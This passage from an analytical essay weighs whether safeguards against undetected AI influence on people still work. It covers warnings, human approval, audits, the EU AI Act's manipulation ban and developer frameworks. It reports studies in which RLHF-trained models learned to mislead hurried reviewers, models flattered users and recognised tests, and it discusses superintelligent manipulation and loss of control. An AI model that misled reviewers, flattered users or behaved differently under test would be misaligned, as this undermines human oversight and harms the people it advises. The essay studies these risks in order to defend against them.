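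There are also reasons to expect a real difference. The partisan warnings named a direction and gave people a motive to resist. People who got either one moved significantly less than people who got the general warning, which is probably the closest of the four screens to the usual chatbot notices. ChatGPT also openly contradicted a belief the person had just stated, so the person knew what to defend and could answer back, whereas an autocomplete user sees half a sentence that she might have written herself.

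An experiment on flattery suggests that knowing the direction of an AI's influence is not enough to resist it. For *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". They trusted the chatbot slightly less, but they were not significantly less sure that they had been right or significantly more willing to make amends.

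The title slightly overstates the evidence. Based on the confidence intervals, the warnings could have reduced people's certainty by up to 0.2 standard deviations, more than the 0.15 that the researchers had chosen as the smallest effect that mattered. The experiment also had no group with a candid chatbot, so it can't show what share of the flattery's influence remained despite the warnings.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the warnings changed how people assessed the chatbot but not how understood they felt, and flattery may work through that feeling. Motive probably matters too, since someone has an obvious reason to argue with an AI that sides with her political opponents but much less reason to argue with one that sides with her against her sister. If so, warnings are least effective against influence that people enjoy.

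### Advertising labels, lessons and consent

Advertising labels share these weaknesses. People can overlook them, as many did in the chatbot experiments, and a "Sponsored" label does not reveal that the chatbot is describing the alternatives in flat language.

Teaching people about AI has not worked well so far, though few researchers have tested it. Ibrahim and colleagues cite an experiment in which a short lesson in AI literacy did not stop people from relying on wrong recommendations from ChatGPT. Lessons on what to look out for have to overcome the bias blind spot, since a student can agree that AI influences people but think it doesn't influence her. Teaching a procedure, such as looking up the alternatives before buying, might work better because she can follow it without feeling influenced.

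Consent protects a person from some wrongs but not from being misled. If she asks an assistant to nag her about exercise, the nagging is not covert manipulation. But she can consent only to an influence that somebody has described to her, so she cannot consent to a slant that nobody knows about. An assistant could also influence her decision to consent, for instance by explaining the settings in a way that makes the intrusive ones sound sensible.

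### Human approval

Many organisations have an employee approve an AI's output before anyone acts on it. Developers also rely on human approval when they train models on people's ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In both cases the reviewer is also the person being influenced, so the safeguard fails if a wrong answer convinces her.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models this way and had real people review their work. Thirty-five people had three minutes to check each answer about a long story, along with the model's argument for it, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked. All of them earned more for correct decisions. After the training, reviewers approved more of the models' work, though it was hardly any better. On the story questions, the share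 of wrong answers that reviewers accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one version of the training and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. The models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and to write less readable programs that passed the simple tests reviewers tend to run.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious faults in the code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The software had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to find the answer. The reward model, which imitates human raters during training, never saw the stories. A model trained this way has little chance of learning to answer correctly and can improve its score only by sounding convincing. When the critics supplied the full text and switched to a newer model in one of the two story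 settings, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

In a reply published with *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, researchers who wrote the original paper defend the design. They argue that cutting off long texts is common in training, and that withholding the story imitates raters who have no time to read it. Their defense would be more convincing if the original paper had mentioned either choice, but the critics say it did not.

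The critics did not repeat the tests with people, and they did not retrain models in the other story setting or in programming. They accept that training on approval can reward misleading answers, but doubt that this experiment shows how often ordinary training does so. Their criticism leaves largely intact the finding that reviewers with three minutes and money at stake accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers that a persuasive model gave them. People without a time limit had established the correct answers. The protection that human approval gives therefore depends heavily on whether reviewers have the time and material to check the answers themselves.

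Later work identifies other ways approval can go wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how a bias toward agreement in people's ratings carries over into a trained model's behaviour. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that just asking "Are you sure?" made models change their answer in 4% to 11% of cases. If the first answer was correct, a reviewer who asked this to be strict would think she had caught an error when she had introduced one.

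Public disapproval can be a safeguard, but only when people notice the influence. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after the model became excessively flattering. That flattery was obvious, and OpenAI might not have withdrawn a subtler version.

### Changing the system instead of the user

The book-shopping experiment allows a rough comparison between warning people and removing the cause. A warning and labels lowered the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, while leaving out the instruction to persuade lowered it by 34.4 points. Shoppers would not need to notice anything to benefit from leaving out the instruction.

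Separating advice from sales would apply the same idea to a whole business. An operator could refuse payment from the companies whose products its assistant compares. British financial advisers have worked under a similar rule since 2013, when they were barred from taking commission on the investments they recommend to ordinary customers. An auditor could check for this separation by reading contracts and the model's instructions, without finding bias in any single answer. No experiment has tested this separation for AI, and it would not remove bias that came from the training data.

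Developers can also avoid training models on what users like. In experiments with simulated users, such training taught a model to target the few who rewarded bad advice. Filtering out the obvious harm is a weaker remedy, because one model then learned a subtler form of harm. A developer who removes a reward for influencing users does not have to recognise every form the influence might take.

Limiting the length and speed of a model's replies is a cruder option. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, these limits removed the models' lead over the best human persuaders, but also led the models to give fewer facts. They would therefore be a poor rule for an assistant that helps people study, but might suit political campaign chatbots better.

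An organisation can restrict who uses an assistant and for what. It might have two people assess a supplier, only one of them with AI help, or keep some staff from using a new assistant for its first few months. The people working without the assistant would also serve as a comparison group, but they would miss out on whatever help it provides.

Writing down one's opinion before consulting an AI is a safeguard that depends only partly on noticing the influence. The person doesn't need to feel that her opinion has changed, because she can compare it with the record, which also guards against misremembering. But she has to look at the record, and it won't show whether the AI caused the change or whether the change was for the worse. Writing an opinion down may also commit her to it, which could protect a correct opinion or make her cling to a mistaken one.

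Tests before release and outside audits don't depend on users noticing the influence, but they do depend on testers noticing it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report* that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous capability. An audit of an assistant's instructions avoids that problem and would catch an operator who had told the assistant to steer people. But it would miss a slant the model had learned in training. Comparing people's opinions or choices is probably the only way to detect that.

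### Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act

The EU has prohibited some AI manipulation outright since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) applies to anyone who puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it, if four conditions hold:

1. **Technique.** The system deploys subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. **Distortion.** The aim or the effect is to materially distort the behaviour of a person or group by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
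3. **Decision.** They take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. **Harm.** This causes significant harm to them or to somebody else, or is reasonably likely to.

This provision prohibits a system only if it meets all of the conditions, according to *Prohibited practices* by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The Commission published guidelines on the prohibitions in February 2025, but they are not binding, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*.

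Awareness matters mainly to the first condition. According to the law firm Freshfields' summary of the guidelines, a technique is subliminal if it can influence people while they are unaware of the influence, how it works or what it does to them. Taken literally, this could cover a text that somebody reads in full without realising it has changed her mind. The summary's example, an image hidden inside another image, is much narrower. A technique is purposefully manipulative if it is designed, or objectively aims, to influence or control behaviour. The word "objectively" seems to allow the definition to cover a system that learned manipulation in training, but the Commission adds that merely incidental manipulation may not count. An assistant with an accidental slant would therefore probably fall outside this definition.

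The second condition is easier to meet, since a distorting effect is enough and the regulator doesn't have to prove that the company intended it. The fourth is much harder to meet. The European Commission thinks that the most harmful therapy chatbots, and the worst designs that trick or hook users, may fall under Article 5 (*Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2026).

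### How would a regulator prove it?

An operator might tell its investment chatbot to hide the commission and steer pensioners into a risky fund. Those instructions would be good evidence of the technique. To show that the chatbot changed people's decisions, a regulator could compare its customers with similar people who used an honest version.

Such a comparison reveals more about the group than about any one customer. If the persuasive model in the book-shopping experiment deterred nobody from choosing a sponsored book, it made the difference for $34.4/61.2$, or about 56%, of the people who chose one. The regulator could be nearly certain that the model had swayed many of them, but only slightly more than 50% confident that it had swayed any particular one. The law helps by referring to groups as well as individuals. According to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited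 AI Practices* (2025), the guidelines also require only a plausible or reasonably likely causal link, rather than a certain one.

Significant harm is difficult to study because researchers cannot ethically run an experiment in which a chatbot might ruin pensioners financially. This is partly why Akbulut and colleagues measured milder outcomes. The regulator would have to combine such experiments with evidence from real customers, such as bank records and complaints. Akbulut and colleagues also point out that small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society. It is unclear whether a regulator could count a very small shift in millions of people's opinions as significant harm to a group.

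National authorities are mainly responsible for enforcement and can impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The enforcement rules began to apply only on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's AI Office also gained powers that day to demand documents, access models for testing and order corrections, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In May the Commission had reported that member states were still designating their authorities and that practical experience was lacking. No decision applying Article 5(1)(a) appears to have been published by early October.

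The Commission saw no immediate need to extend the list of prohibited practices in Article 5. One of its sources was a database of 3,791 AI incidents, gathered mostly from media coverage. Media coverage is a reasonable way to find scams and deepfakes, but it will not include influence that nobody noticed. If regulators wait for complaints, Article 5 will in practice depend on people noticing the influence as much as a warning label does. The AI Office's access to models at least allows it to look for such influence without waiting for a victim to complain.

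### Developers' rules on manipulation

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the Act. It lists harmful manipulation among four severe risks that developers of the most advanced models must assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Its description of manipulation mentions attempts to influence large populations or important decision-makers, particularly where people cannot reasonably detect the influence. Akbulut and colleagues note that the Code, like the Act, still defines the danger mainly by its outcomes. They argue that tests before release should also count manipulative attempts, since developers can observe these before anyone is harmed.

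Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets thresholds at which a model's abilities call for extra protection. The manipulation threshold concerns models that someone could misuse, on a severe scale, to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. A mild, unintended slant would therefore not reach it, even in an assistant with hundreds of millions of users. The company published the first results of its manipulation tests on Gemini 3 Pro in a report under the framework.

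In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the severe risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks. It said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its tools for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. These measures can restrain a model or an operator, but they do not make a model's release depend on tests of how much it changes people's minds.

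Anthropic's constitution, a January 2026 document on how its Claude models should behave, rules out influence that exploits psychological weaknesses or bypasses a person's reasoning. Claude is supposed to treat it as a warning sign if it would not want to disclose how it is influencing someone, or if that person would be upset to find out. This test depends on the model, rather than the user, recognising the influence, so a model whose training had led it to mistake flattery for kindness could flatter people and still pass every time.

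Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and that most risk management remains voluntary. A company can therefore weaken its own rules, and it can also misjudge whether it has followed them.

The table starts with the safeguards that depend most on the target.

| Safeguard | What has to work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI label | The target reads it and becomes more critical | No meaningful effect on persuasion in a chatbot test (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) |
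| General warning | The target works out the direction and size of the bias | No detectable benefit for autocomplete; some for classifying tissue images |
| Warning about flattery | The target resists agreement she enjoys | Less trust, no reliable drop in influence (Ibrahim and colleagues) |
| Warning of partisan bias | The target distrusts the AI and argues back | Persuasion fell 23% to 28%, though the AI was arguing for the expert view (DiGiuseppe and Robison) |
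| Disclosure of aims and instructions | The operator is honest; the target responds | Persuasion fell by about half (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) |
| Advertising label | The target connects the label with the AI's arguments | Drop of 5.7 points, possibly chance |
| AI literacy | The target applies the lesson to herself | Little tested; one short lesson did not help |
| Consent | Somebody can describe the influence in advance | Untested as a protection |
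| Human approval | The reviewer has time and material to check | Hurried reviewers accepted about two thirds of wrong answers (Wen and colleagues; training method disputed) |
| Recording one's view first | The target consults the record | Untested as a protection |
| No instruction or payment to persuade | The operator complies; an auditor can check | 34.4 points fewer sponsored choices without the instruction |
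| No training on user approval | The developer removes the reward | Simulated users only |
| Shorter, slower replies | The operator applies the limit | Removed the AI's lead over expert persuaders |
| Restricted exposure | Some people stay unexposed | Needed for comparison; untested as a protection |
| Tests before release | Testers measure the right effects; the model behaves normally | Can detect average shifts; models increasingly recognise tests (Bengio and colleagues) |
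| Outside audit | Auditors get access and know what to look for | Little direct evidence on manipulation |
| Article 5(1)(a) | A regulator finds the case and proves all four conditions | No published decision apparent |
| Developers' own rules | The company measures honestly and keeps its rules | Mostly voluntary; effect on users unknown |

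## Does the possibility of undetected influence make safeguards pointless?

Every safeguard depends at some point on human judgement, and many of the people who write rules and run tests now use AI in their work. In 2023, California congressman Ted Lieu used ChatGPT to write a resolution supporting Congress's focus on AI (McQue, *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws*). Senator Tommy Tuberville asks ChatGPT about Medicare on long drives and likens it to talking to an expert, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). ProPublica reports that the US Department of Transportation has used AI to draft an aviation rule.

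Officials who look for manipulation use AI too. The DRCF (2026), a forum of four British regulators, reports that all four have given their staff AI tools. One of them, the Competition and Markets Authority, built AI agents that go through online purchases as a customer would and look for tricks such as fees that appear only at checkout. This work helped it open investigations into eight businesses.

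Developers use AI to test AI. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 acknowledges that the company used the model to debug the software that evaluated it, and that a misaligned model could have exploited this.

These examples show that the people in step 3 of the argument, who design, run and judge safeguards, are already exposed, but not that an AI has distorted anyone's judgement. The conclusion in step 5, that safeguards are pointless, is a much stronger claim.

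### The regress of checkers

Suppose a ministry asks an auditor whether an AI assistant has been slanting its officials' advice. The auditor uses the same assistant, so the ministry asks a regulator to check the auditor, then learns that the regulator's staff use it too. Each added check is open to the same doubt, because the assistant may also have influenced the people doing the checking.

*Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (Yampolskiy, 2016) describes the same regress for mathematical proofs and software. A proof is only as trustworthy as whoever checked it, and that checker needs checking too. The last checker is typically a single human, whose mind nobody can verify. This is especially a problem when the concern is AI influence, because the AI may have influenced that person.

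Training could make undetected influence reinforce itself. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that if developers trained models on ratings from people whose judgement had already deteriorated, training would reward the conditions that make human oversight ineffective. The paper recommends auditing people's approval against independent measures of how well they oversee the system. The regress objection can be raised against this audit too, since the auditors' judgement may also have been influenced.

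The regress rules out certainty, but it doesn't show that checking is useless, and Yampolskiy doesn't claim that it does. He thinks that more independent checking makes an error steadily less likely, and that people can get as much assurance as they are willing to put resources into. The regress supports step 5 only if the added checks would all fail together. *Artificial Influence* (2023) gives a reason to worry that they might. If machines came to hold most of society's persuasive power, people's beliefs could become highly correlated with those of the machines, and agreement among a hundred reviewers might then be very weak evidence that they were right.

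### The case for not building such systems

Some writers think that nobody could safely control the most capable AI systems, or even that the only safe course is not to build them. Yampolskiy suggests that capability and control trade off, so the more intelligent a system is, the less anyone can predict or verify what it will do. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) extends this reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

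*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives a mathematical version of this argument based on Rice's theorem, which says that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program behaves in some specified way. Suppose an otherwise safe program is changed so that it does something unsafe as soon as it finishes its original task. The new program is unsafe exactly when the original would eventually finish. A perfect safety checker could therefore tell whether any program will ever finish, which Alan Turing proved to be impossible.

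Gumbau Mezquita applies the theorem to systems that rewrite themselves, and argues that no procedure can always tell whether a safe system will still be safe after its next change. Having a second AI supervise the first would not help, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI would also have to be general, and would need its own supervisor. Only a narrow system that has stopped changing what it does could have a lasting safety certificate.

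Rice's theorem is a weaker obstacle than it sounds. It rules out a checker that is always right about every program, but most safeguards need much less than that. The theorem applies to ordinary software as well as AI, and engineers still prove useful things about particular programs. They can write a program so that it is easy to verify, and refuse to run any program they can't verify, even though this excludes some safe ones. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that someone could verify one fixed system at one moment.

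Other reasons for avoidance concern manipulation more directly. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), people have some defences against human manipulators, but a superintelligent AI could find very different methods that they are not prepared for. It might first earn a person's trust and later only nudge her when she is choosing between two actions. The paper compares the AI's advantage to that of an intelligent adult talking a child into something, and proposes a "Scientist AI" as a safer path. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a camp that expects a superintelligence outside human control to end human civilisation, perhaps partly by manipulating people in ways that reliably override their judgement.

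If these writers are right, a reviewer's approval would mean little once the system had started talking to the reviewer, so people would have to refuse the system before anyone built it. A government could agree to a ban before its officials had ever used such a system, and inspectors could look for large data centres without having to judge whether a conversation was honest.

I think this is the best argument for avoidance, but it does not support step 5.

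A ban is also a safeguard. People have to decide what it covers, look for breaches and resist calls to repeal it, and existing AI systems could influence them at every stage. So if the possibility of undetected influence makes safeguards pointless, a ban is pointless too. Anyone who prefers a ban must think that some safeguards withstand influence better than others.

The reasons for a ban also concern superintelligence and do not apply to an autocomplete tool. People could refuse to use such tools, but that would only partly protect them. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* points out that a politician who avoided AI would still read staff memos and web pages that AI had shaped. It also recounts that in January 2026 the US defence secretary announced plans to put leading AI models on every network in his department.

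### Safeguards that need less judgement

People can make some decisions before they are exposed to an AI. A company might write down in January that it will withdraw a new assistant if users' opinions of the company's suppliers shift by more than five points compared with those of non-users. If the shift reaches eight points by June, users may feel that it is harmless, but the rule would still apply. Somebody could still persuade the company to change the rule, so any change could require the consent of people who have not used the assistant. The rule may also turn out to be bad, and committing to it in advance makes it harder to correct.

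Physical limits need even less judgement while they are operating. If an AI controls the water entering a tank, a wide enough overflow pipe will stop the tank from bursting, whatever the operator believes about the AI. The AI would have to get someone to block the pipe, which is much more conspicuous than getting someone to approve a reading. But physical limits mostly restrict what a system can do, and they can't keep a chatbot from changing someone's opinion of social media.

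Some answers are also much easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,633 takes a while by hand. If an AI proposes 89 and 97, anyone can multiply them to check, and the AI's persuasiveness can't change the result. Proof-carrying code applies this idea to software. Whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof that it obeys a stated safety policy, and a simple checker verifies the proof step by step. The checker can be far less capable than the program's author. This weakens the claim that every supervisor must be as general as the system it supervises, at least where people can state precisely what they want to prove.

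Formal proofs usually can't rule out manipulation. An engineer might prove that an assistant never sends an email without the user's approval, but this would not show that the user had good reasons to approve. Yampolskiy also asks whether a proof could contain an attack on its own checker. Gumbau Mezquita argues that proof-carrying code and physical containment always give up some of the system's generality, the speed of verification or the exactness of the guarantee. That may well be true, but these tradeoffs don't make the protection pointless.

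### How much do extra checks add?

Suppose three checks protect against a slanted assistant, and influence has compromised each of them with a probability of 30%. If they fail independently, all three fail with probability $0.3^3 = 0.027$, or 2.7%. Now add a 10% chance that a single cause compromises all three, such as an assistant that all the reviewers use. The probability that all three fail becomes

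$$0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.3^3 = 0.1243,$$

or about 12.4%. (The common cause also raises each check's own chance of failure to 37%. If that had stayed at 30%, all three would still fail about 11% of the time, so most of the damage comes from their failing together.)

| Number of checks | All fail, no common cause | All fail, 2% common cause | All fail, 10% common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 31.4% | 37% |
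| 2 | 9% | 10.8% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 4.6% | 12.4% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 2.2% | 10.2% |
| 10 | Less than 0.001% | 2.0% | 10.0% |

With a 10% common cause, going from three checks to ten hardly helps. Reducing the common cause to 2% helps far more, even with only three checks. An organisation could do this by choosing checks that have little in common, such as an audit of contracts, a comparison with people who don't use the assistant, and a limit on the assistant's spending. Three reviewers who all consult the same model would be a poor choice.

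The calculation assumes that one working check is enough to stop the harm. If the organisation follows a majority vote instead, it makes the wrong decision whenever at least two of the three checks fail, which happens 21.6% of the time even if the checks fail independently. Letting any one check block a decision avoids this but produces more false alarms. If each check wrongly objects to 10% of good decisions, at least one of the three will object to about 27% of them.

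All of these probabilities are invented, and nobody has measured how likely AI influence is to compromise several real checks at once. But the table does show the flaw in the regress argument. Each new check can be open to the same kind of doubt as the others without being likely to fail for the same reason. Extra checks would add nothing only if a common cause were certain, or if they failed whenever the existing checks did.

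### Choosing for the cases where it matters

Someone might accept all this and still worry about global influence, which would reach every check. The usual answer is a dominance argument from decision theory, where one option dominates another if it is never worse and sometimes better. If an AI totally controls what people think, no choice they make will help, so they lose nothing that matters by adding a safeguard. If its influence is only partial, the safeguard may help. People should therefore base their choice on the cases where influence is partial.

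The table gives invented amounts of harm for each case.

| | No influence | Partial influence | Total control |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Safeguard | 1 | 60 | 1,000 |

This isn't strict dominance, because the safeguard costs 1 unit when there is no influence to prevent. But the last column is the same in both rows, so it can't affect which row is better. If $p$ is the probability of partial influence and $q$ the probability of no influence, the safeguard reduces expected harm by

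$$40p - q.$$

The safeguard is worth having as long as partial influence is more than one-fortieth as likely as no influence. Suppose the probabilities are 10% for partial influence, 80% for none and 10% for total control. The safeguard then reduces expected harm by 3.2 units. If total control were 90% likely and the other two kept their proportions, the reduction would shrink to about 0.36. A higher probability of total control makes the safeguard less valuable, but by itself it can't make removing the safeguard the better choice.

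The argument also gives people a reason to install a safeguard they can't test, as long as it has some chance of working and little downside.

### Can a safeguard make things worse?

The dominance argument assumes that a safeguard reduces the harm from partial influence. But a safeguard might increase that harm by making people feel safe enough to rely on AI more. Suppose an assistant misleads its user in 2% of the decisions she brings to it, and she brings it 100 a year. A filter halves the rate to 1%. Reassured, she starts bringing it 300 decisions a year, and it now misleads her three times a year instead of twice. She is worse off with the filter, unless the assistant's good advice on the extra decisions makes up for the added harm.

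Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, make a related and more drastic argument. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not prevent the fall, so it would be kinder to refuse. Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly occur.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the outcome to be.
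3. Safety measures raise the level of power that AI can be expected to have reached at its first failure.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues use "failure" to mean something like an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. The argument's conclusion is that people should not provide the safety measures. They regard this conclusion as highly implausible and present the argument as a puzzle about which premise to reject. They also do not recommend rapid AI development without protection, since they mention a ban on some kinds of AI research as one possible response.

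They expect optimists to reject the first premise because safety could improve faster than the danger grows. They reply that safety measures have to pass through fallible people, such as regulators and programmers, which limits how reliable the measures can become. Undetected influence would make this bottleneck worse. They add that near-perfect safety requires precision, like hitting an ever smaller bullseye, whereas damage does not. Even so, it doesn't follow from safety being difficult that failure is certain. If failure isn't certain, we have to weigh the disasters that safety measures prevent against those they only postpone.

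Cappelen and colleagues also discuss an example close to the dominance argument. A terrorist is going to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, and only the village can be saved. Saving the village means that the first attack will be a larger one, on the town, but they agree that one should obviously save it. They doubt that AI is like this, partly because safety measures could hasten the final disaster. They suggest that if AI seems safe, it will attract more funding and become dangerous sooner.

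The chalk comparison fits some safeguards much better than others. A reassuring label is like chalk if it encourages people to use a chatbot for bigger decisions. So is an employee who is supposed to review an AI's decisions but just approves them quickly, a problem that *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) describes. A limit on which decisions the AI may handle is more like a rule that the climber must stay below ten feet, because it directly restricts the exposure that, according to the argument, safety will increase.

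If an assistant without safeguards misleads people in small ways they don't notice, they will keep relying on it. Refusing a climber chalk helps because the climber falls early and stops, but these people will have no early, harmless failure to stop them. This is a reason to prefer safeguards that reveal influence over ones that merely reassure people, and to measure whether people's use of an assistant changes after a safeguard is introduced.

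### Does the argument undermine itself?

If AI can influence any belief, it can influence the belief that safeguards are pointless. That belief would presumably help an AI with the goal of reducing safeguards. By the argument's own standard, people who accept step 5 cannot know that they accepted it for good reasons.

Yampolskiy notices a similar problem with his own claim that nothing can be completely verified. He acknowledges that his argument is unverifiable and not guaranteed to be correct, "but probably is". That seems sensible, but by the same reasoning we may call a safeguard probably effective even if we can't verify it.

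A defender of step 5 could reply that she doesn't need to trust her reasoning, because she is only showing that people who trust theirs end up in trouble. This may be enough to defend the claim that nobody can know whether safeguards work, but not the claim that they are pointless. Calling them pointless is a confident judgement about their worth, and someone who has suspended judgement has no more reason to remove a safeguard than to install one.

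Dismissing the whole argument as possible propaganda would be unfair, though, because the same suspicion applies to the belief that safeguards work, which might be even more useful to a manipulative AI. People can also check parts of the argument without trusting whoever told them about it. Dai published his version in 2018, before people had chatbots like today's, and readers can do the probability calculations by hand.

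### Could any observation count against it?

Researchers can test claims about local influence, since a large randomised comparison that finds no shift is evidence against a substantial average effect.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that an assistant is slanted. A study would find a shift in opinions 90% of the time if the assistant is slanted and 30% of the time if it is not. Finding a shift should raise her estimate from 10% to 25%, and finding none should lower it to about 1.6%. She can't accept the first change and refuse the second, because the two possible estimates, weighted by how likely each result is, must average 10%, her original estimate.

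A hypothesis that fits every result equally well gains no support from any of them. The claim of global AI influence becomes such a hypothesis if its believers dismiss every study that finds no influence because the AI may have hidden it from the researchers. Believers who do this can't also cite the autocomplete experiments as evidence.

An untestable claim may still be true, but it doesn't help people choose between safeguards or decide whether to use one at all. People may move from the testable claim to the untestable one without noticing, for instance by starting with evidence about a particular assistant and concluding that no evidence can be trusted.

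### The cost of suspecting everything

Blanket suspicion makes people reject good information as well as bad. In *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2020) showed some people a general warning about misleading articles on social media. The warning made true headlines, as well as false ones, seem less accurate to them. Tagging particular headlines as disputed or false did not reduce belief in untagged true headlines. The bias warnings that DiGiuseppe and Robison tested had a similar drawback to the general warning, since they made people less willing to accept what most economists think.

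Whether suspicion does more good than harm depends on how much of the information is bad. Suppose an assistant gives 100 pieces of advice, five of them slanted, and a suspicious user throws out a fifth of the advice at random. On average she avoids one slanted piece and loses 19 sound ones. A specific check that catches three slanted pieces and wrongly rejects five sound ones would protect her better while discarding much less good advice.

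Suspicion doesn't reliably lead people to the truth. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes how a politician might respond if one AI accused another of lying to her. She might work out which was right, but she might also stop trusting both, side with the one she prefers, or dismiss the episode as the kind of mistake AIs make. The essay suggests that people will need agreed procedures for getting useful answers from AIs that disagree.

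*The Boundaries of Automation* (2026) argues that the aim should be to keep AI influence compatible with human agency, not to remove it. The paper objects to influence that undermines people's ability to recognise, inspect, contest or redirect it. A safeguard can protect some of these abilities even when it can't guarantee that people will notice every influence.
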